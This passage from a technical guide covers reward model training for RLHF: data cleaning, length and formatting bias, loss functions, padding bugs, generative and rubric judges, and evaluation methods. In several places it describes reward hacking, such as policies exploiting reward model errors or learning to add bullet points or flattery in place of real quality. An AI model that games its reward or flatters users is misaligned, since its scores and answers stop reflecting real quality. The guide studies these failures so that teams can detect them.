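High agreement among AI labellers therefore doesn't show that they are right. A team should have people label a random sample of the unanimous pairs as well as the disputed ones. At $4 per human label and three labels per pair, 300 pairs cost $3,600. If the human majority rejects 27 of the 300 AI labels, the disagreement rate is 9%, give or take about three percentage points. A reviewer can then read the 27 pairs to see whether the disagreements share a cause.

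### Pairs built from a checkable rule

Some preference pairs can be labeled without a human or AI judge. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A model writes the poem twice, once with the rule in the prompt and once without. The poem that follows the rule becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one. Both are stored under the prompt that includes the rule, because the label would make no sense without it.

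A short program should check that the chosen poem follows the rule about first letters and the rejected one doesn't, because a model can break the rule when asked to follow it or follow it by chance when not asked. The two poems may also differ in other ways. In Lambert's example, the poem written without the rule was also worse, so a reward model could learn to score quality and ignore the first letters. To reduce this problem, a team can sample several responses to the prompt that includes the rule, then pair one that follows it with one that doesn't.

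The same method works for word limits, required formats and mathematical answers, but the label covers only what the program checks. If the presentation prompt asks for a reply under 60 words, the program will label a 50-word insult as better than a kind 70-word reply. Such pairs should supplement ordinary comparisons, and a person should read a sample to find responses that follow the rule but are otherwise bad.

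### Cleaning the dataset in order

**1. Removing duplicates and benchmark prompts.** Liu and colleagues delete any pair whose conversation, chosen response and rejected response all match another's. This misses pairs with the same two responses but the opposite label, which a second search that ignores the labels can find. Opposite labels from different annotators may be real votes, so the team should combine them instead of deleting one.

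To keep benchmark questions out of training, Liu and colleagues remove pairs that share a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the initial matches were false alarms, such as common phrases, so someone should check the matches before deleting the pairs. Removing duplicates before splitting off the test set also keeps copies from ending up in both the training and test sets.

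**2. The team should drop truncated responses.** If a response reached the generation limit before the EOS token, annotators may have rejected it just for being unfinished. Truncation can also happen later, when a conversation exceeds the reward model's input limit, so the team should count tokens with the reward model's tokenizer and drop or shorten any pair that doesn't fit.

**3. Reviewing strong disagreements with a trial reward model.** The team can split the data into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every pair has a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. Pairs whose label gets less than a 10% probability (a score gap of −2.2 or lower) go to a reviewer, who checks whether the cause is a mistake, an ambiguous prompt or a difference of values.

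*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four public datasets, mainly with DPO. In the main test, the method with the highest average reward used votes from six public reward models and removed a pair when most of them disagreed with its label. Removing pairs usually worked better than flipping their labels. On HelpSteer2, the average reward was 6.51 without cleaning, 6.83 after removal and 5.46 after flipping. Many of the flagged prompts were greetings or vague questions, a problem that flipping the label can't fix.

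Skywork gained from flipping preference labels, and people agreed with 92% of the flips chosen by its human-guided reward models. They agreed with only 60% of those chosen by two of the team's older models. A team without a well-tested reward model should therefore remove bad pairs or have people relabel them. Yeh and Li suggest removing 20% to 30% of the data, but on UltraFeedback, removing 10% to 40% of the pairs, starting with those with the smallest score gaps, lowered the average reward at every level tested. Teams should decide how much to remove based on what reviewers find.

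Before deleting anything, the team should compare the flagged pairs with the whole dataset. If the shorter response won 35% of all pairs but 80% of the flagged ones, the trial model has probably learned to favour longer responses. Deleting those pairs would remove the best evidence against that bias.

**4. Balancing length and formatting** comes last because the earlier steps change the balance. It also requires finding out whether people chose longer responses for their length or their quality.

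### Telling a better response from a longer one

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, each with one response from model A and one from model B. A's response is always longer, and annotators chose it in 65% of pairs. A may give better answers, or annotators may simply favour length. To separate the explanations, the team can look at the 1,000 pairs in which A's response is less than 10% longer:

| A's win rate in length-matched pairs | Likely explanation |
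|---|---|
| 64% | A's answers are better, and length matters little |
| 57% | Quality and length both matter |
| 51% | Length, or something that comes with it, explains nearly all of A's lead |

With 1,000 pairs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 65% corresponds to a score gap of 0.62 and 57% to a gap of 0.28. In the middle case, then, a little under half of A's lead remains once the lengths match. The matched pairs should cover the same kinds of prompts as the rest, since A may be brief only on easy questions.

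Longer answers can contain more useful advice, so a lower win rate doesn't prove that annotators were rewarding length itself. To test this, an editor can cut repetition and filler from a few hundred of A's longer responses while keeping all the advice. New annotators then compare either the original or the edited version with B's response. If A wins much less often after the cuts, annotators were rewarding length.

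If they were, the team can remove some of the pairs in which the longer response won. The full dataset has 6,500 such pairs and 3,500 in which the shorter response won. Removing 1,860 of the 6,500 leaves 8,140 pairs in total and lowers the longer response's win rate to 57%, the rate in the middle row. It makes sense to start with near-ties, where an irrelevant feature is most likely to have decided the label. Forcing the rate down to 50% would also remove a real difference in quality.

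The same comparison works for formatting. If responses with bullet points win more often, the team can check whether the model that uses them still wins in pairs where both responses have bullet points or neither does. Conflicting labels can also make a reward model depend on formatting. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to pick up accidental cues such as plain text.

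## Training the reward model

Once the preference pairs are clean, the reward model takes little code: a language model, one extra layer and a one-line loss. Most of the difficulty is in formatting its input text correctly, because formatting mistakes usually make the scores worse without producing an error message.

### The head, the score and the loss

Reward model training usually starts from the SFT model, which already handles the prompts and the response format. The reward model then also shares a base model with the policy, which helped in the PPO experiments from *RewardBench 2*.

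At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Normally a final layer turns this list into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, a team replaces that layer with a linear head. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results, sometimes with a constant called the bias, to give one score. Training normally adjusts the rest of the model as well as the head.

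The head can produce a score at every token, but only the score at the EOS token counts, because only that position comes after the whole response. The standard recipe discards the other scores in both training and use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains. Huang and colleagues print the scores for a summary that ends "leave me alone?". The scores are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24 for those three words and the question mark, then 0.65 for the EOS token, so the reward is 0.65. The earlier scores don't reliably measure the quality of the response so far, because the loss never trained them directly. A different end marker would also work. Huang and colleagues cite a talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy mentioned that OpenAI's newer systems read the score at a dedicated reward token.

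The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the annotator's choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the warm reply to the presentation prompt at 1.2 and the blunt one at 0.4. If the annotator chose the warm reply, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose the blunt reply, the gap is −0.8, the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability, so it is more than twice as strong for the wrongly ordered pair as for the correctly ordered one (0.69 against 0.31). Two equal scores give a loss of 0.693, so an average loss that stays near that value means the model isn't learning to tell the responses apart.

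Lambert reports that teams usually train for only one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. On later passes, the model can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones.

### Settings from 2024 and 2025

Huang and colleagues' summarisation work is a well-documented example from 2024. Skywork-Reward-V2, whose data pipeline the previous section described, shows how a larger and more recent project differs:

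| Setting | Summarisation models, 2024 | Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The team's own SFT models, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training pairs | 92,858 | 26 million |
| Batch size | 64 | 256 in early runs, 10,240 in final runs |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ with cosine decay | Varied with model size in early runs, with linear decay; constant in final runs |
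| Maximum length | 638 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| Loss | Plain log-sigmoid | Plain log-sigmoid |

Skywork used 280 times as many pairs as the summarisation models, but its final batch size was so large that one pass takes only about 2,540 updates, compared with 1,450 for those models. Liu and colleagues found that the larger batch reduced training computation by about 35% without changing final performance. A team with 50,000 pairs can't copy that setting, because it would get only five updates per pass.

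Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size and training stage without tuning it, so their value is a sensible first try. They drew the head's initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the length of the hidden state. When *d* is 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016, which keeps the first scores small. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, to match their PPO setup.

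Training depends only on the differences between scores, so it doesn't fix their overall level. Across four seeds, the mean validation score averaged 4.8 for the largest model and 0.9 for the middle one, and the middle model's mean had a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. After training, the researchers centred the scores by adjusting the head's bias so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. If the references average 2.3, the bias falls by 2.3, and a response that used to score 3.1 now scores 0.8.

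Centring the reward model's scores matters when the training code combines them with fixed numbers. Huang and colleagues' PPO code gives a score of −1 to any response without an EOS token. This penalises the response if ordinary responses score around 0, but favours it if they score around −3.

### Bugs that produce no error message

Using the EOS token for padding can stop an SFT model from learning to end its responses, and it also causes the reward model's score to be read from the wrong position. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and steps back one place, which should land on the EOS token. If the two tokens are the same, the code finds the EOS token itself and reads the score one place too early. In the summary above, the reward would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. A finished response would also get the same score as one cut off just before its EOS token, because a language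 model's output at one position can't depend on later tokens. A separate padding token prevents this.

Another common method counts the real tokens and subtracts one to find the last position. This works when the padding is on the right, as it usually is in reward-model training. But a policy that generates text in batches needs its prompts padded on the left, so the same code can work in training and fail during reinforcement learning. With four padding tokens followed by ten real ones, the last real token is at position 13, counting from zero, but the method reads position 9. These lines find the right position with padding on either side, given a mask that marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0:

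```python
positions = torch.arange(mask.size(1), device=mask.device)
last = (mask * positions).argmax(dim=1)
```

A team can test its code by scoring the same responses twice, once with padding on the left and once with padding on the right. For Huang and colleagues' largest model, the two scores differed by about 0.0005 on average, so a much larger difference suggests a bug. In conversations, the marker that ends a turn can appear several times, and the code has to take the score from the last one.

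A mismatched chat template is harder to notice. The template is the set of markers that shows a model where each message begins and who wrote it. If the policy's responses arrive in a different format from the one used to train the reward model, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The mismatch can be small, such as a missing system message or a duplicated opening marker. It is much worse if the two models have different vocabularies and the code passes the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, because the same ID then stands for different words. The code should convert the response to plain text and apply the reward model's own template. If the preference pairs contained only final answers, the code should also remove the policy's reasoning before scoring.

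You can expose most of these differences by printing one training example and one reinforcement learning example exactly as the reward model receives them, including markers. A stronger test is to score a few hundred held-out pairs with both the training code and the scoring code used in reinforcement learning. The scores should match almost exactly.

### Changing the loss or the number of models

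The plain loss treats a slight preference and a strong one alike. A margin loss subtracts a number *m* from the gap before applying the formula, with a larger *m* for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

For the pair scored 1.2 and 0.4, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.80, so training pushes harder to widen the gap than it would with the plain loss. But the gap no longer converts correctly into a probability. If people prefer the warm reply 73% of the time, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0. With a margin of 1 on every label, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.65, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 84%.

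Meta used a margin in the loss for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale, according to Lambert. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, and every version with a modified loss had a lower average score than their own earlier model. They caution that they tested only one model series. The plain loss is still the better default, and a margin is worth adding only if it improves results on the team's own data.

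A prompt with nine ranked responses gives 36 pairs and one with four gives six, so without reweighting the first prompt counts six times as much as the second. Pairs from the same prompt also overlap heavily, and Lambert explains that shuffling them through the dataset makes the reward model overfit. InstructGPT's solution was to keep all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and average their losses. This also saves computation, because the model scores each response only once.

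The open Starling models used a loss for the whole ranking instead. The probability of the correct order is the probability of picking the best response from the full set, times the probability of picking the second best from the rest, and so on. The loss is the negative log of this product. If three responses, ranked from best to worst, score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the first probability is 60% and the second is 67%, so the correct order has a probability of 40% and the loss is 0.92. With only two responses, this is the same as the ordinary pairwise loss.

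With separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, a single score doesn't have to measure both. Meta trained two for Llama 2. It used the safety score if the prompt came from the safety set or if that score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. If a reply to the presentation prompt recommended borrowing a friend's prescription sedatives and scored below 0.15 for safety, it would keep that low score however useful its other advice was. The rule for choosing between the scores needs testing, since Anthropic's single-purpose reward models did worse than chance on the other kind of comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a design that needs less compute, one model with a separate head for each quality.

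Label smoothing is for labels with random errors. Under the plain loss, a wider gap always lowers the loss, even on a mislabelled pair. Smoothing treats every label as having a small chance ε of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log \sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. With ε at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so training does not push the scores farther apart than that. But the method treats the label on an obvious choice as no more certain than the label on a close one. If several people labelled each pair, the share of votes for each response is a better target.

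### Generative reward models

A generative reward model retains a language model's ability to generate text. It takes the prompt and usually two responses, often reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then outputs a verdict. A team can prompt an existing language model to do this or train one for the task.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters as a judge. The judge scores each of two responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). During training, it loses one point for each point of error in any of the three numbers, and ten points for breaking the output format. If it scores the responses 4 and 3 and ranks the pair 2, and the human labels are 5, 3 and 2, its reward is −1. NVIDIA also shows it every pair in both orders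 to reduce position bias.

When the judge scores a policy's responses, the ranking is used to break ties. If both replies to the presentation prompt get a 4 and the ranking is 3, meaning the first is slightly better, the first reply's score becomes 4.5 and the second's becomes 3.5. A response's reward is its average score over two such matches.

Comparing responses with a generative judge can take a lot of compute. NVIDIA samples 16 responses to each of 128 prompts per training step, so comparing every pair would take 120 judgements per prompt, or 15,360 per step. NVIDIA instead arranges the responses in a ring and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16 judgements per prompt, or 2,048 per step. If each judgement averages 1,000 tokens, the judge generates about two million tokens per step. A scalar reward model (the kind with a linear head) would process each of the 2,048 responses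 once and generate no tokens. *IRPM* (2026) proposes training a generative judge to score responses one at a time, which removes the need for pairs, but the judge still has to write out each judgement.

A common way to turn a generative reward model's verdicts into rewards is to compare each response with a reference response and use the probability of the verdict token. But when the model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning has usually already determined the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and gives little information about how much better one response is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same data. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but most of its advantage disappeared when they used its token probabilities for reinforcement learning. Rewarding responses by how many comparisons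 they won, instead of by token probabilities, raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

A reward model that reasons before its verdict doesn't always provide a better training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasons first and one that answers immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at 961 on an Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501.

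This result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The ratings came from a larger model that answered immediately, so it may have shared some preferences with the immediate judges. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The experiment did not include scalar reward models.

A judge can also choose the right reply for a bad reason. In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user froze during a presentation. The judge prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

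Two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. Two judges are too few to prove that the reasons caused the different outcomes, especially because another language model rated whether the reasons were sound.

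Training a judge only on its verdicts may make its reasoning less sound. For Qwen3-14B, this training raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised the share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues also required the reasons to agree with a reference explanation, accuracy reached 76.3% and the unsound share fell to 29.2%. A team that trains a judge should therefore read its reasons for a sample of correct verdicts as well as for its mistakes.

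### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces the general question of which response is better with a list of criteria for one prompt. A judge checks each criterion, and a weighted average gives the reward. In the form used in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), with $w_i$ for a criterion's weight and $s_i$ for the judge's score on it,

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A rubric for the presentation prompt might look like this:

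| Criterion | Weight | Warm reply | Blunt reply | Sympathy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a step the person can take before tomorrow | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contains no bad advice | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledges the person's stress | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.83** | **0.50** |

The table makes it easy to see why a response got its score, and a team can change the priorities without collecting new labels. It also shows a weakness in the rubric, which gives half marks to a reply with no useful content, two-thirds of them for avoiding bad advice. Making the first criterion a requirement would fix this case, but training a policy against the list will expose other gaps. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore adds an overall quality score to the rubric, along with code that checks strict requirements such as word limits. The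 rubric and code only need to be written once per prompt and can be reused for every response to it.

Rubric scoring can be cheap on short tasks. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. Judging cost about $12 for 50 training steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent for each of 12,800 responses, excluding the experts' time. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first epoch to 0.825 in the third, then declined, so even this small run needed checkpoints.

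### What current systems use, and when to choose a scalar model

Several recent technical reports describe a move towards generative judges. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same 235-billion-parameter base model as Nemotron 3 Nano's judge and is also trained on HelpSteer3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy judges responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its responses together. DeepSeek credits this with better results from very few human annotations. However, a model that judges its own work may miss the same errors it makes, so independent human checks matter more.

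*GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of rules, trained reward models that output scores, and generative judges. Its developers found the trained models efficient and consistent but easier for a policy to exploit than the generative judges, which were noisier. Setting a judge's temperature to zero reduces the noise, as Lambert notes, but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

Benchmark results don't clearly favour either generative or scalar reward models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared open models on RM-Bench, where the worse response in each "hard" pair has the more attractive style. Generative models did better on those pairs, and scalar models did better on the easy ones, where the better response also has the more attractive style. But better data can compensate for the scalar models' weakness. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.3 on three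 benchmarks after training on about 20,000 examples, while Skywork's best scalar model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, averages 89.7 on the same benchmarks.

A scalar model works better when a team has plenty of reliable preference pairs and needs to score many responses with little compute, as in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with large groups. It also suits preferences that people can express by choosing between responses but not by writing criteria, such as preferences about humour. A generative judge is better when labels are scarce, when the criteria change often, or when judging a response requires working through a calculation or a long argument.

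A team can also combine immediate verdicts with written reasoning. Wu and colleagues' model gives a verdict first and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is low. This used 22.5% fewer tokens than reasoning about every pair, with almost no change in accuracy. The saving was 39% on the easiest benchmark but only 6% on the hardest, so a team with mostly difficult prompts would save few tokens.

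## Testing a reward model before optimising against it

Reinforcement learning magnifies a reward model's errors, so it helps to look for them before training a policy. A team can start with tests that need only existing data, then move on to those that need edited responses and new human judgements.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs, slice by slice

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. An average can hide large differences within the test set. Huang and colleagues' smallest reward model, with 1 billion parameters, had an overall accuracy of 62.8%, but it scored 50.8% on one batch of annotations, about the same as guessing, and 77.1% on another. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.9%. It did much better than the smaller model on the first batch (65.3%) and slightly worse on the second (74.5%), and its accuracy across batches ranged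 from 63.4% to 77.1%.

Accuracy also varied with the annotators' confidence ratings, which ran from 1 to 9. The largest model scored 79.5% on pairs rated 1, 58.9% on pairs rated 4, 58.1% on pairs rated 6 and 76.5% on pairs rated 9. Huang and colleagues treat 1 as very low confidence and find the high accuracy there surprising, but it seems more likely that 1 meant a strong preference for one summary and 9 a strong preference for the other. That would explain why accuracy is lowest in the middle and why the results have no entry for 5.

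A team should break down the reward model's accuracy by topic, language, conversation length, annotator and strength of preference, and by whether people chose the longer or the shorter response. If accuracy is 80% when people chose the longer response and 45% when they chose the shorter one, the reward model is relying on length.

The most important slice contains responses from the policy that the team is about to train. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models for the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs came from that policy, and took the remaining pairs from UltraFeedback. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human annotators. The reward model trained without any of the policy's responses had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback (76.2%) but the lowest on the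 policy's responses (58.7%). The one trained only on the policy's responses scored 63.0% on UltraFeedback and 66.0% on the policy's responses. Testing only on UltraFeedback would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for training this policy.

Small slices give unreliable results. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 pairs, 4.5 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. With 20 slices, one will probably fall outside its margin by chance, so a surprising result needs checking on more pairs before anyone acts on it. Retraining with other random seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the resulting models are all tested on the same pairs.

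Huang and colleagues also compared their reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's. The two larger models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 72.6% and 76.7% of pairs, but the smallest agreed on only about 40%. GPT-3.5 isn't always right, but agreement below 50% is a good reason to read the pairs on which it and the reward model differ.

### The highest accuracy that noisy labels allow

An accuracy of 69% sounds poor, but annotators also disagree with one another. Suppose that every pair has one correct label and that each annotator gives it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *a* is

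$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

If two labellers agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers did on summaries, the probability *q* that a label is correct is 0.84. A perfect reward model would therefore score only about 84%, because about 16% of the test labels would be wrong.

The same reasoning can correct an observed accuracy for errors in the test labels. If a model picks the correct label with probability *t*, a single test label is correct with probability *q*, and the model's errors are independent of the annotators', the model matches the test label with probability *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*). For an observed accuracy of 68.9% and a *q* of 0.84, *t* is about 78%.

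The 84% ceiling also assumes that all pairs are equally difficult, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that annotators always agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but now a perfect model also scores only 73%. Any other mix of difficulty gives a ceiling between these two values:

| Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling if all pairs are equally hard | Ceiling if pairs are either obvious or coin flips | Ceiling on majority-of-three labels, if all pairs are equally hard |
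|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 65% | 87% |
| 73% | 84% | 73% | 93% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 96% |

The assumption of independent errors can fail too. Annotators who share a misconception agree more often than equally accurate annotators with independent errors would. A reward model that learns the same misconception can then score above the true ceiling. The agreement rate should come from the same kind of pairs as the test, before any filtering and with ties handled the same way. A test accuracy well above the ceiling suggests a problem, often that the training data contains copies of the test pairs.

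### Calibration

Accuracy measures only how often the response people chose scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 should correspond to 73% accuracy and a gap of 2 to 88%. To check this, a team sorts the test pairs by the absolute gap between their scores and divides them into perhaps ten groups of equal size. It then plots each group's average gap against the share of pairs in which people chose the higher-scored response, with the formula's curve on the same plot.

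| Shape of the plot | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the curve | The gaps match people's choices | Nothing |
| Rises, but stays below the curve | The gaps are too wide | Divide all scores by a constant |
| Rises, but stays above the curve | The gaps are too narrow | Multiply all scores by a constant |
| Flat | A wide gap is no more reliable than a narrow one | Check the labels and the training |
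| Rises, then falls at the widest gaps | The model may be using a shortcut | Read the pairs with the widest gaps |

Suppose people chose the higher-scored response in only 75% of the pairs with a gap of 2. In the formula, 75% corresponds to a gap of 1.1, so dividing all scores by about 1.8 would correct that part of the plot. Dividing doesn't change which response gets the higher score, so accuracy stays the same. In the RLHF objective, dividing the scores by 1.8 has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying β by 1.8.

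A team that tunes β anyway can therefore tolerate score gaps that are too wide or too narrow by the same factor on every prompt. Errors that differ between types of prompt are more serious. If the gaps are about right for coding prompts but twice as wide as they should be for emotional ones, no single β suits both. Separate plots for the main types of prompt will reveal this.

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score gap, but their reward models didn't follow the formula's curve closely. They suggest this was partly because the test set was so varied, with pairs from 241 pairings of models, compared with 47 in the training set. Poor calibration on such a test set may mean that the reward model has met unfamiliar responses, so familiar and unfamiliar sources are worth plotting separately.

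### Controlled edits

Neither accuracy nor calibration shows which features of a response affect its score. If the flattering replies in a test set also happen to be longer, either feature could explain why they score higher. A controlled edit changes one feature and leaves everything else alone. For the presentation prompt, the edits might look like this:

| Feature | Before | After | How the score should change |
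|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Practise the slides twice tonight. | Set aside some time tonight to practise the slides, and once you have practised them, practise them again. | No increase |
| Formatting | Three short tips in a paragraph | The same tips as bullet points | Little change, unless people prefer the list |
| Flattery | The original reply | "What a thoughtful question!" plus the original reply | No increase |
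| A fact | At 130 words a minute, ten minutes is about 1,300 words. | At 130 words a minute, ten minutes is about 3,000 words. | Clear decrease |

People can write a few dozen edits by hand. A language model can produce hundreds, but it often makes other changes too, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each response twice. Suppose a warm reply with a few typos scores 1.2. A language model rewrites it to be blunt but also corrects the typos, and the new version scores 1.0. Comparing the two suggests warmth adds 0.2. The language model then rewrites the blunt version to be warm again, and this third version scores 1.5. The second and third versions both have corrected spelling, so the difference between them, 0.5, is a better estimate of the effect of warmth.

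This works if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add as much to a warm reply's score as to a blunt one's. It fails if, for example, the language model adds practical advice whenever it adds warmth. To check for this, someone should compare the lengths of the replies in the rewritten pairs and read a sample.

People also have to judge the edited pairs, because they may like a feature that raises the score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to exaggerate five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They tested four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. For each feature, they used 100 pairs, with three human judgements per pair.

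A reward model's strong preference for a feature is a problem only if people don't share it. The reward models favoured the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of this is noise, because when people are evenly split, even an ideal model will differ from the majority vote of three people about half the time. Comparing overall preference rates is safer. The commercial judges favoured the response that flattered the user in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, against about 50% for people, a gap too large to explain by noise in individual votes. The reward models were much closer to people on that feature.

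The reward models' training data may explain some of these biases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses had a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated response was the rejected one. This lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in the models' scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. A benchmark score can therefore stay about the same while a bias gets better or worse.

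After correcting one bias, a team should repeat all the edits. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Beigi and colleagues in which training policies to exploit either length or flattery also increased the other. The paper also warns against trying to remove all correlation between length and reward, since some of it is justified.

Other kinds of edit cover problems that the table misses:

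- **Edits to the prompt.** *Reward Auditor* (2025) adds typos or emphasis to the user's message, which shouldn't change which response is better. According to *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a benchmark called reWordBench found large drops in accuracy after small edits that preserved the meaning.
- **The same phrase in good and bad responses.** *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) adds a flattering opening to chosen and rejected responses at a rate of 30%, then measures accuracy again. A drop shows that flattery can outweigh quality.
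- **Equally good answers.** *RewardBench 2* includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise training may push the policy towards "red" for no good reason.

Testing a reward model on deliberately inserted factual errors can make it look better than it is. RewardBench 2 reports that reward models more easily rejected factual errors that a language model had been told to make than ones that models had made naturally. The factual test should therefore include real mistakes from the current policy.

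### Best-of-n sampling

The next test uses the reward model to choose among responses, without training a policy. For each of a few hundred prompts, the team samples 16 responses from the SFT model and picks the one with the highest score. People compare it with one drawn at random from the other 15, without knowing which is which. If the scores were random, people would prefer the highest-scoring response in 50% of these comparisons on average.

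At the earlier price of $4 per label, a test with 300 prompts and three labels per pair costs $3,600. If the selected responses win 60% of the time, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the reward model is clearly better than chance. It is also useful to test the longest of the 16 responses. If people like it as much as the highest-scoring one, the reward model may have learned little besides length.

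The team can repeat the test with *n* = 4 and *n* = 64 responses. A larger *n* moves the selected responses farther from the reference model in KL terms, so it gives a rough preview of longer training. The win rate should rise with *n*, or at least level off. If it drops when *n* goes from 16 to 64, the reward model is giving its highest scores to responses that exploit its errors.

A language model can replace the human judges, but it should be independent of the reward model, so it shouldn't have labelled the training data or come from the same model family. The second condition matters because RewardBench 2 found that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model higher than other reward models do. The effect was small but consistent across nearly a thousand prompts.

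RewardBench 2 also tested how well accuracy predicts this kind of selection. It used 113 reward models to choose between 16 responses from a Tülu 3 SFT model on seven public benchmarks. There was a strong correlation (0.87) between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result on those benchmarks. However, most of the benchmarks score objective tasks such as mathematics and code, so the result is weaker evidence about people's preferences. The paper also tested responses from stronger models, but so many were correct that the choice between them made little difference. For the same reason, prompts that the SFT model nearly always answers well are uninformative in a team's own test.

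Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size. A good best-of-n result is therefore necessary for reinforcement learning to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

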